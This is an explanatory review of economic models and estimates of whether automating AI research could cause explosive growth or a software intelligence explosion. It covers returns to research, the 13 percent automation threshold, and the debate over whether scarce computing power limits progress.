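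Efficiency and capability each have their own r. For efficiency, r means the same as before. For capability, r measures how quickly AI progress raises the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, halving the share of human-only tasks raises that ceiling almost sixfold, because the same researchers cover half as many tasks and those tasks were limiting the rest of the research.

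Tadepalli uses recent AI progress to estimate an r of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Growth explodes in 49 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other inputs combined. The calculation covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments or training could still prevent an explosion that the model allows.

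Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since coding agents appeared, each point has added about 9 percent, though that figure has been rising.

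### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) put software, chips and the rest of the economy into one semi-endogenous model with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI improves software and chips, so the same money runs more AI workers, which improve software and chips further. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output is spent on more chips.

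The size of the AI workforce depends on how much money has gone into chips, how much computing power a dollar buys and how efficiently the software uses it. To see whether growth explodes, suppose this workforce grows by 1 percent and add up the further growth that results:

- Software research: AI does a share f₁ of the tasks, so research effort rises by f₁ percent. Software eventually improves by r₁ × f₁ percent, where r₁ is the returns to software research.
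- Chip research: chips improve by r₂ × f₂ percent in the same way.
- Other research: technology in the rest of the economy improves by r₃ × f₃ percent. That raises output, and a richer economy also builds more machines and offices, which raises output again. The total gain is r₃ × f₃ divided by labour's share of income, and spending on chips rises in proportion.
- Goods and services: AI does a share f₄ of the work that people used to do. Output first rises by f₄ percent times labour's share. Once the economy has added to its other capital, the gain reaches f₄ percent, and spending on chips again follows.

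Growth explodes if these four effects add up to more than the original 1 percent:

r₁ × f₁ + r₂ × f₂ + r₃ × f₃ / (labour's share) + f₄ > 1

The first two terms are the technological loop and the last two are the economic loop. If the total is below one, each round of feedback is smaller than the last, and the economy settles at a higher, steady growth rate.

Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for the whole economy. With labour's share at 60 percent, the third term is 0.53 × f₃. If AI does the same share f of the tasks everywhere, the total is (1 + 5 + 0.53 + 1) × f, or 7.53 × f, which passes one when f reaches 13.3 percent. This gives the paper's best-known result, that automating 13 percent of tasks would be enough for explosive growth.

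| Where AI does the work | 13.3% of tasks everywhere | All software research, 5% of everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Chip research | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Other research | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Goods and services | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total before rounding | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The effect of automation grows steeply near the threshold. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their own summary of the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that 8 percent automation would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and only another 5 percentage points would make growth explosive. But they add that an economy just over the threshold might take many decades to reach its singularity.

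The right-hand column is well over the threshold. With r at exactly 1, software research alone would give steady exponential progress, and a little automation elsewhere makes that progress accelerate. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, the economy then reaches a singularity within six years, partly because AI progress is already fast. The computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year, so software efficiency doubles in less than eight months. If the first doubling took that long, even the simple software loop with r at 1.25 would reach its singularity in about five years.

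### What the 13 percent depends on

Chip research supplies two-thirds of the total at the threshold, although it is a tiny part of the economy. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to 28 percent. If AI worked only in production and in research other than software and chips, it would have to do 65 percent of the tasks. The six-year case depends much more on software. With the other inputs unchanged, it stops being explosive if r for software is below about 0.67, which is well within the range of published estimates.

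The model's baseline also has a task elasticity of one, so adding AI workers can raise research effort without limit, even if only people can do some of the tasks. Suppose AI does 13.3 percent of research tasks and the number of AI workers rises a thousandfold. At an elasticity of one, research effort grows 2.5 times, and another thousandfold increase multiplies it by 2.5 again. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI workers could raise research effort only about a third above what people would achieve alone. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and show in an extension of the model that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks quickly enough.

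The share of work that AI automates is an input to the model, so the model cannot show when that share will reach the 13 percent threshold. In Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, AI does 27 percent of all work by itself, about twice the threshold, but growth stays below the explosive range because the scenario leaves out most of these feedback loops.

The six years also depend on the savings rate, the share of income that people invest in chips and other capital. The condition for an explosion assumes that this investment rises in proportion to output, but the threshold is the same whatever the share. A higher share makes the explosion come earlier because the economy gets its additional AI workers sooner.

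The final assumption is that software progress makes AI more useful everywhere, from laboratories to shops. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI gets rapidly better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but improves much more slowly at other valuable work. AI software could then improve explosively without explosive economic growth. The software progress might also be brief. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

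### The odds for each loop

A year before the paper, three researchers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated how likely each feedback loop is to accelerate after AI has taken over all the work in it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, gave these odds, which they call rough:

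| Feedback loop | What AI does | Accelerates by itself | Accelerates together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Develops better algorithms and training methods | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the equipment to make them | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots | 80% | 90% |

The last loop is considered the most likely to make growth explode because it depends little on scientific luck. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so any improvement in robot design raises the return above one. Scarce raw materials lower the return, but in the past new methods have more than made up for scarcity.

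The combined odds are higher because the loops' r values add up, so several weak loops can accelerate together. If the loops were independent, the odds would be higher still, since the chance that at least one of the three would accelerate by itself would be 96.5 percent, even before adding their r values. The Forethought researchers put the combined odds at only 90 percent because the same problem could weaken every loop. More intelligence may not help much with research that is waiting for experiments.

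These are the odds that progress would accelerate at all, leaving aside regulation and other human decisions to slow it down. They are not the odds of explosive growth by a particular date, and the loops run at very different speeds. Ord estimates that an AI can redesign the software tools around itself in seconds, while developing a better way to train models takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

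## How quickly do new ideas get harder to find?

The 13 percent threshold depends on the values that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues chose for r, the returns to research. Their values for chips (5) and the whole economy (0.32) match those in one well-known study, which both camps cite. Less evidence supports their software value of 1, and published estimates range from well below 1 to well above it.

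### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, compared how fast technologies improve with how many people work on improving them:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

To get the effective number of researchers, they divided research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. If ideas always took the same effort to find, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady growth, and research productivity would stay level. Instead it fell almost everywhere they looked:

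- Chips: The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping that up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year.
- Crops: In raising the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year on average.
- Medicine: Research productivity in developing new drugs fell fivefold between 1970 and 2015. For each published clinical trial on cancer, patients gained more than 8 years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but only a little over 1 year in 2006.
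- The US economy: Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year.

Individual companies show the same pattern. According to *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017), a Stanford press release on an earlier version of the study, research productivity fell steadily at more than 85 percent of the publicly traded firms examined. The average decline was about 10 percent a year.

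These figures also give β, which measures how much harder research gets as a technology improves. It equals the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of the technology. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research productivity fell by 7 percent, so β is 0.2. For the economy, productivity grew by less than 2 percent a year while research productivity fell by 5 percent, so β is 3.1. Bloom and colleagues assume that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1), which makes r equal to 1/β.

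| | Chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in research productivity per year | about 7% | about 5% |
| β | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| r | 5 | 0.32 |
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | 1.15 times | 8.6 times |

### Why both camps cite the same study

Economists who doubt an explosion usually point to the first row. With research productivity falling 5 percent a year, the US needs twice as many researchers about every 14 years to keep productivity growing at the same rate. A large one-time increase in research, whether from people or AI, would therefore raise growth only temporarily.

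People who expect an explosion point to the last row. Chip research got harder more quickly than research in general, but only because chips improved so quickly. Each doubling of chip density took 15 percent more research than the one before. If the number of AI researchers doubled each time chip density did, they could easily do the extra research. Whether a feedback loop accelerates depends on how much harder research gets with each doubling of the technology, not on how many years each doubling took in the past.

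The result therefore depends heavily on which technology is studied and how its progress is measured. A chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful for every purpose. If its usefulness rose by a fixed amount with each doubling, the same historical data would imply much steeper diminishing returns. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that it is often unclear whether to measure a technology by some quantity or by its logarithm. So an r of 5 for transistor counts is weak evidence of how fast chips make the economy more productive.

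### Does research effort explain the growth?

Erdil and colleagues also reanalysed data on the US economy from 1948 to 2014. They fitted a version of the idea production function that allows for random fluctuations and found an r of about 0.25, close to the original 0.32. But research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly over the period that it is very hard to estimate λ and β separately. For that purpose, the 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations.

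They also could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that λ is zero, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. The historical series alone barely supports the link, so anyone who uses 0.32 is relying on good reasons from outside the data to think that research raises productivity.

The measure of productivity is also unreliable, because TFP is a remainder and absorbs any errors in the figures for output, labour and capital. For China between 1978 and 2004, one published estimate of TFP growth is 3.6 percent a year, while another, based on different GDP figures, is close to zero. With the same research effort, the second estimate would give an r close to zero, well below the r from the first.

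Critics of Bloom and colleagues mostly accept their data but dispute what it means. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, agree that research effort in farming has risen a great deal relative to productivity growth, but dispute that this shows researchers have become less productive. In a review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy also found "considerable consensus about what the data show". Growiec, McAdam and Muck (2023) ask whether research productivity would still have fallen strongly if economists counted research equipment as well as researchers. The answer makes a very large difference for AI, where the most important equipment is computing power.

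### Estimates for AI software

To estimate r for software, researchers must measure how much the software has improved. They usually track the computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new program matches an old one's performance with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled.

Chess offers unusually good data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess engine that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which rise as they win more games. Stockfish's developers had measured how much its rating improves with more computing time, and doubling that time adds about 99 points. The researchers could therefore convert the engine's rating history into a history of its efficiency, including a sudden jump in 2020 when it began to use a neural network. They estimate that r for chess is about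 0.8, slightly too low for an explosion.

Most other kinds of software have no such detailed record, so Erdil and colleagues combined an average rate of progress with broad starting assumptions about λ and β. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) collects the results. The table adds the estimates for chips and the US economy for comparison.

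| Field | r | Improvement when total research doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 5 to 7 | 32 to 128 times |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 3.5 | 11 times |
| AI that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 1.6 | 3.0 times |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| Linear programming, a method for planning problems | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Chess | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
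| US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | 1.2 times |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, which is closer to today's leading AI than the other software in the table. Even there, the 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate measures effort by the number of researchers in the field, so it ignores changes in their skill or computing power.

They then raise the estimate for two reasons. Companies also improve models after the main training run, for example by teaching them to use tools, and those gains multiply the gains from better training. More efficient training also lets companies build more capable models, which may be worth more than running extra copies of the old ones. They think either effect could double r, and their best guess is 1 to 4. But computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress may have come from running more and larger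 experiments. If the stock of chips stops growing, they expect an r of 0.5 to 2.

### A calculation for OpenAI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI first repeated the older approach, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates of r were above one for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, but the ranges were very wide. They then tried a more direct method, replacing the number of papers with OpenAI's research inputs between 2022 and 2025.

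If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth of software divided by the growth of research inputs. Ho and Whitfill used four numbers, the first three of them continuously compounded growth rates:

- Software efficiency grew at a rate of 1.1, which means it tripled each year.
- Computing power grew at a rate of 1.3, or 3.7 times a year, judging by OpenAI's spending on it.
- Staff grew at a rate of 0.85, or 2.3 times a year.
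- Computing power made up about 67 percent of research costs, and staff the other 33 percent. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which would make the share 59 percent. Counting only research staff and including their shares in the company raises it to about 75 percent, and Ho and Whitfill took the average.

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

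An r of 0.96 is just below one, but it is the return to increasing staff and computing power together. In a software intelligence explosion, only the AI workforce grows. If labour accounts for a third of the research input, increasing labour alone by 1 percent raises that input by only a third of a percent. The relevant r is then about 0.96 × 1/3, or 0.32, which happens to match the estimate for the whole US economy. The same correction also brings all of Ho and Whitfill's paper-based central estimates below one.

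The reduction to a third assumes a compute-labour elasticity of exactly one, but the evidence on that elasticity is disputed. The lower the elasticity, the more limiting fixed computing power would be.

### How fast has AI software improved?

The calculation is very sensitive to the first number. For some time, the standard estimate was a tripling each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three sources that put the halving time for computing needs at 6 to 8 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Newer estimates are often higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published the same month, Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for models released between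 2023 and 2025.

The next table puts these rates into Ho and Whitfill's formula and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r with growing compute | r with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50 times | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 60 times | 3.6 | 1.2 |

With fixed computing power, r passes one only if software efficiency improves more than 30-fold a year. That rate is within the range of published estimates but well above most central estimates. The growth of computing power matters less. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows compute spending growing 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x a year at Anthropic as of November 2026. Either rate would change the 0.96 by little more than a tenth.

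The highest software figures probably shouldn't go into this formula. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the resources needed to match an earlier model's abilities fall. Followers can catch up partly by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho mentions an early example, DistilBERT, that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of software progress usually leave out the resources used to train the teacher. Distillation also doesn't show anyone how to build a better model.

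### Which way the errors run

Some faults in the data make r look too low. OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities and other companies. For instance, language models contain residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a neural network and were strongly inspired by work on image recognition. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies, so including universities would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. But the correction may be small if few academic ideas work at the scale of the largest models.

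Assuming a constant rate of software progress could also make estimates of r too low. If progress was speeding up, as the arrival of reasoning models may suggest, research effort was growing faster than needed to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. The true r would then be higher than the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of inputs. If progress was slowing down, the true r would be lower than this ratio.

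Other faults make r look too high. Paper counts leave out most of the unpublished work at AI companies. If that work has grown faster than the number of papers, as seems likely, more effort went into each improvement than the estimates assume.

Improvements in data are a larger problem. Ho thinks most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, such as carefully filtered text, examples written by other models and practice tasks for AI agents. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Counts of papers and OpenAI's staff numbers both leave out the people who produce this data, so the estimates credit their work to AI researchers. Automated researchers could still generate and check a lot of data themselves, in which case better data would be another way for AI to improve AI.

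Some measured software progress may also come from growth in computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a bigger advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, in larger training runs. In experiments that Ho describes, it was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 10^23 calculations gives an advantage of more than 20,000 times. An estimate of software progress would count these gains as years of steady invention, even though companies had mainly been scaling up two old ideas, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. These gains would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

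The 20,000 figure comes from extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain. Further evidence comes from a survey in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the same pattern can support an argument for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Ho weighed faster measured progress against this dependence on scale and came to see an explosion as less likely.

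It is harder to tell whether the last fault makes the estimates of r too high or too low. As Tadepalli objected, these models mostly count better AI researchers as if they were extra ones. If smarter researchers are worth far more than extra ones, r is higher than the estimates. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, so if intelligence is the right measure of output, r is lower. Tadepalli's separate estimate for efficiency avoids mixing it with intelligence but is no more precise.

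Even a perfect estimate of past r might not apply to automated research. The idea production function was designed for an economy in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, but here it has to describe a workforce that grows a thousandfold. With enough researchers, the equation allows any amount of progress in five minutes. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that such models leave out how well researchers can divide up work and combine the results. For example, two teams that do the same work produce only one set of ideas. If better technology raises the limit on useful teamwork as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If the limit rises more slowly, the explosion takes longer, or automation leads only to a higher but steady rate of progress.

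### How large and fast could an explosion be?

Even if r is above one, progress might speed up only slightly or soon reach a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate the years after AI takes over all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. They assume that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher at an AI company.

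Their median value for r is 1.2. They reached it in six steps:

1. Start with the estimate for image recognition, 1.4.
2. Double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable.
3. Raise it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
4. Lower it to 3, because computing power for experiments no longer grows.
5. Lower it to 1.7, because researchers can no longer find the easy improvements that appear with each new scale of hardware.
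6. Subtract 0.5, because returns are likely to worsen by 2030, leaving 1.2.

The corrections for fixed hardware in steps 4 and 5 reduce r by a little under 60 percent, which is close to the two-thirds in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. Most of the gap between 1.2 and 0.32 comes from steps 2 and 3, which almost triple r before any correction for hardware. The doubling in step 2 is based on small machine-learning experiments and on studies of how productivity varies among people, and Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that such adjustments are speculative. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

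The simulation has three other main inputs. The first is how much automation speeds up software progress at the start, which ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is how much further software can improve before it reaches a fundamental limit, which ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Over that range, r falls steadily to zero. The third is how much extra researchers add when they work in parallel. In the median case, doubling their number makes progress only 1.23 times as fast.

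Davidson and Houlden measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both software and chips. The progress from GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to ChatGPT counts as three years.

| Progress from software alone | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

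Much of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump in the pace of progress. They assume that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, by a broad measure that includes gains in capability, so the jump cuts the doubling time to 11 days. With r at 1.2, the next doubling takes 97 percent as long as the first, so progress accelerates only slightly and begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

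A much lower r would prevent an explosion. If r is 0.32 and the other inputs keep their median values, each doubling takes more than one and a half times as long as the one before. Software then doubles about six times in the first year, compared with four times a year recently, and progress slows after that. The same eightfold jump would therefore produce only a short burst of progress.

Davidson and Houlden also tested a version in which each new generation of AI has to be trained, a requirement that is part of Ord's objection to smooth models. The results barely changed, because Davidson and Houlden assumed companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. It is still unclear whether training can keep getting shorter without making the AI worse.

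The limit on software improvement is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden began with a rough estimate that a person's brain performs about 10^24 calculations in 30 years of learning. They assumed that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take 10^28 calculations, so AI could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They then guessed that better teaching material, far more practice than a lifetime allows and freedom from the physical constraints of a brain could together make AI 10^4 to 10^10 times as efficient as human learning. No one has observed software gains of that size in AI. The largest well-documented example they mention is a hundredfold improvement in training efficiency over three years.

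A distant limit matters most for the extreme outcomes. Ten years of progress in one year would be about a ten-billion-fold improvement, which is possible only if the limit is at least that far away and r stays high until AI gets close to it. Thirty years of progress in one year would need a limit far beyond their range, or an entirely new approach to AI. Ho is more sceptical, even about much smaller gains, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15 percent.

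## Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computing power?

Ho and Whitfill assumed a compute-labour elasticity of exactly one when they cut r from 0.96 to 0.32 for a fixed stock of chips. At that value, adding researchers always speeds up research, although doubling their number does less than doubling both researchers and chips. If the elasticity is below one, a fixed stock of chips limits the speed of research however many AI researchers there are, while if it is above one, enough extra researchers can make up for the missing chips. Estimates for AI companies range from about zero to 2.6, so they don't show which case applies.

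### What the experiments are for

Researchers usually can't tell from theory alone whether an idea will improve an AI model, so they train a model to find out. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give an example in *TasteVal*. A researcher has about 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million of them to train a small language model. The researcher might throw out spam and cookie notices, or repeat the scarce Zulu pages. To find out whether either change helps, the researcher has to train the model on the new selection and measure how well it predicts text it wasn't trained on.

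Companies run such tests at many sizes, and the tests together use far more computing power than training the models the public sees. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs, and the other 90 percent went into experiments.

Small experiments need little computing power, but their results may not hold for larger models. Whitfill and Wu note in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an algorithm that suits GPT-2 might be bad for the much larger GPT-4. Small experiments can also miss useful methods. Multi-query attention, a way to save memory inside a language model, looked unimportant in 2019 because researchers mostly tried it on models too small to run short of memory. It later became a standard part of several large models.

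### A formula with two inputs

Whitfill and Wu split the research effort S in the idea production function into research compute K and labour L:

S = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the compute-labour elasticity and γ is the weight of compute. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows while K does not. Whether progress explodes depends on σ:

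| Compute-labour elasticity | Effect of ever more labour | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Below one | Research effort approaches a ceiling | β is below zero, so ideas get easier to find |
| Exactly one | Research effort keeps rising, but more slowly than labour | r × (1 − γ) is above one |
| Above one | Research effort eventually rises as fast as labour | r is above one |

The condition in the top row is very hard to meet. If ideas got easier to find as software improved, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

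To calculate the ceiling, suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so that S is also 1. As L grows without limit, its term in the formula shrinks towards zero and S approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). An elasticity of 0.83 means ρ is −0.2, so research can become at most 0.5^(−5), or 32, times as fast. An elasticity of 0.71 means ρ is −0.4, so the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6. The table shows how quickly research approaches these limits.

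| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Equal weights are a generous assumption. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, close to its share of OpenAI's research costs, the ceiling of 32 falls to about 8 and the ceiling of 6 falls to less than 3. The table also assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 32 becomes 6.

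Progress could still be very fast under a ceiling that rules out a singularity. At 32 times today's speed, AI software would make decades' worth of recent progress in a year, until new ideas became much harder to find.

### The argument from factories

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that limited computing power would stop a software explosion early. They said they knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they borrowed one from American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research is similar, they wrote, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

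Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates for other parts of the economy correspond to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87 and ceilings between about 2 and 100. He thinks the right value for AI research is higher than most of these.

His objection to the extrapolation is hard to answer. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation could multiply AI labour by thousands. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers makes research 38 percent faster at an elasticity of 0.71, 40 percent faster at 0.83 and 41 percent faster at one. No study of real companies could reliably tell these results apart. But however many researchers are added, research can become at most 6 times faster at an elasticity of 0.71 and 32 times faster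 at 0.83, while at one there is no limit.

Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has too few machines for them, but over the years its managers can find methods that use more labour. Davidson expects AI researchers to make this kind of adjustment in days or weeks, though they might still need experiments to learn which new methods work.

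He also points out that economists measure the effect of having more workers, while automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its typical one. Their median answer was six times. The survey is weak evidence because it rests on eight guesses, but few people in the field would say that the quality of researchers makes no difference.

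Most of the exchange concerns the experiments. Very capable researchers could design them better, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, as Forethought pointed out in its earlier report on automated AI research. If training a model of a given ability takes half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of that ability. Software progress then increases the supply of both labour and experiments. If both grow equally fast, research effort grows with them whatever the elasticity, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds one.

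A sceptic can answer that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models keep growing, so better software doesn't increase the number of such experiments a company can run. Davidson objects that the number the whole world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. He argues that if these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

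Henry Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, thinks this overlooks how large "small" experiments have become. At a leading company, one may use dozens or hundreds of the most powerful chips, far more computing power than such experiments used a few years ago. Experiments of that size probably show which ideas will work in the largest models. If Josephson is right, a fixed stock of chips still limits how many useful experiments a company can run, but the limit won't necessarily tighten as the largest models grow.

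Finally, Davidson argues that the ceilings are too low to believe. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would improve AI software less than 10 times as fast as today, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below 30 times. This is his weakest reply because it relies on intuition about the point in dispute. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

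He settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1 and concludes that compute would probably not limit the early stages of an explosion. But with a thousand times as many researchers, his lower value already makes research only a third as fast as an elasticity of 1 would. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will bring a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) within a year. Ho gives a similar event a 15 percent chance, which falls inside that range, so the two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments.

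### The same formula applied to a tiny lab

The ceilings also depend on when they are calculated. An economist studying a lab with today's chips but only a thousandth of today's researchers, who gave compute and labour equal weights and used an elasticity of 0.71, would conclude that no amount of hiring could make the lab's research more than 6 times as fast. But if the weights are equal at today's labs, the same formula implies that expanding the small lab to today's staffing would make its research about 200 times as fast. These calculations can't both be right, so a ceiling of 6 for today's labs holds only if labour and compute are about equally important now.

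There is some reason to think that more researchers can make up for scarce computing power. AI companies pay very high salaries and also spend heavily on chips, which suggests that they would benefit from more of both. Since 2012, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown roughly a hundred-millionfold, while the number of people doing the research has grown perhaps a few thousandfold. If researchers and computing power were poor substitutes (a low elasticity of substitution), one of the two should by now be so abundant that more of it would be nearly worthless. Companies should also be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips get cheaper, but they aren't.

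Someone who believes in a low elasticity can avoid both problems by counting experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Those models have grown along with the stock of chips, so the number of these experiments has changed much less than the stock. Each experiment has also become more expensive, which would explain why companies keep spending so much on computing power.

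### What AI companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity both ways, with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on how buyers respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to labour, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more compute per employee. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the formula above implies:

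ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here H is the number of staff, w is their average pay and p is the price of a unit of computing power. An elasticity of 2 means that when compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to pay, the company uses about 2 percent more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu allowed for permanent differences between the companies and estimated σ as the slope of the best-fit line. In the other version, they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which adds the size of its training runs to the equation.

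| Data | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The two versions give opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of their spending that went to staff fell. Raw compute therefore looks like a strong substitute for labour. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, but companies cut back on them so little that they took a growing share of spending. Buyers who respond this way to a higher price usually have no good replacement, so experiments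 and labour look like near-perfect complements. The estimated elasticity of −0.10 is impossible in the model, which doesn't allow values below zero, but it is well within the margin of error of zero.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar. That is too generous for raw compute, since 0.89 is below one and would bring back a ceiling. Calculating compute prices differently is enough to change the conclusion.

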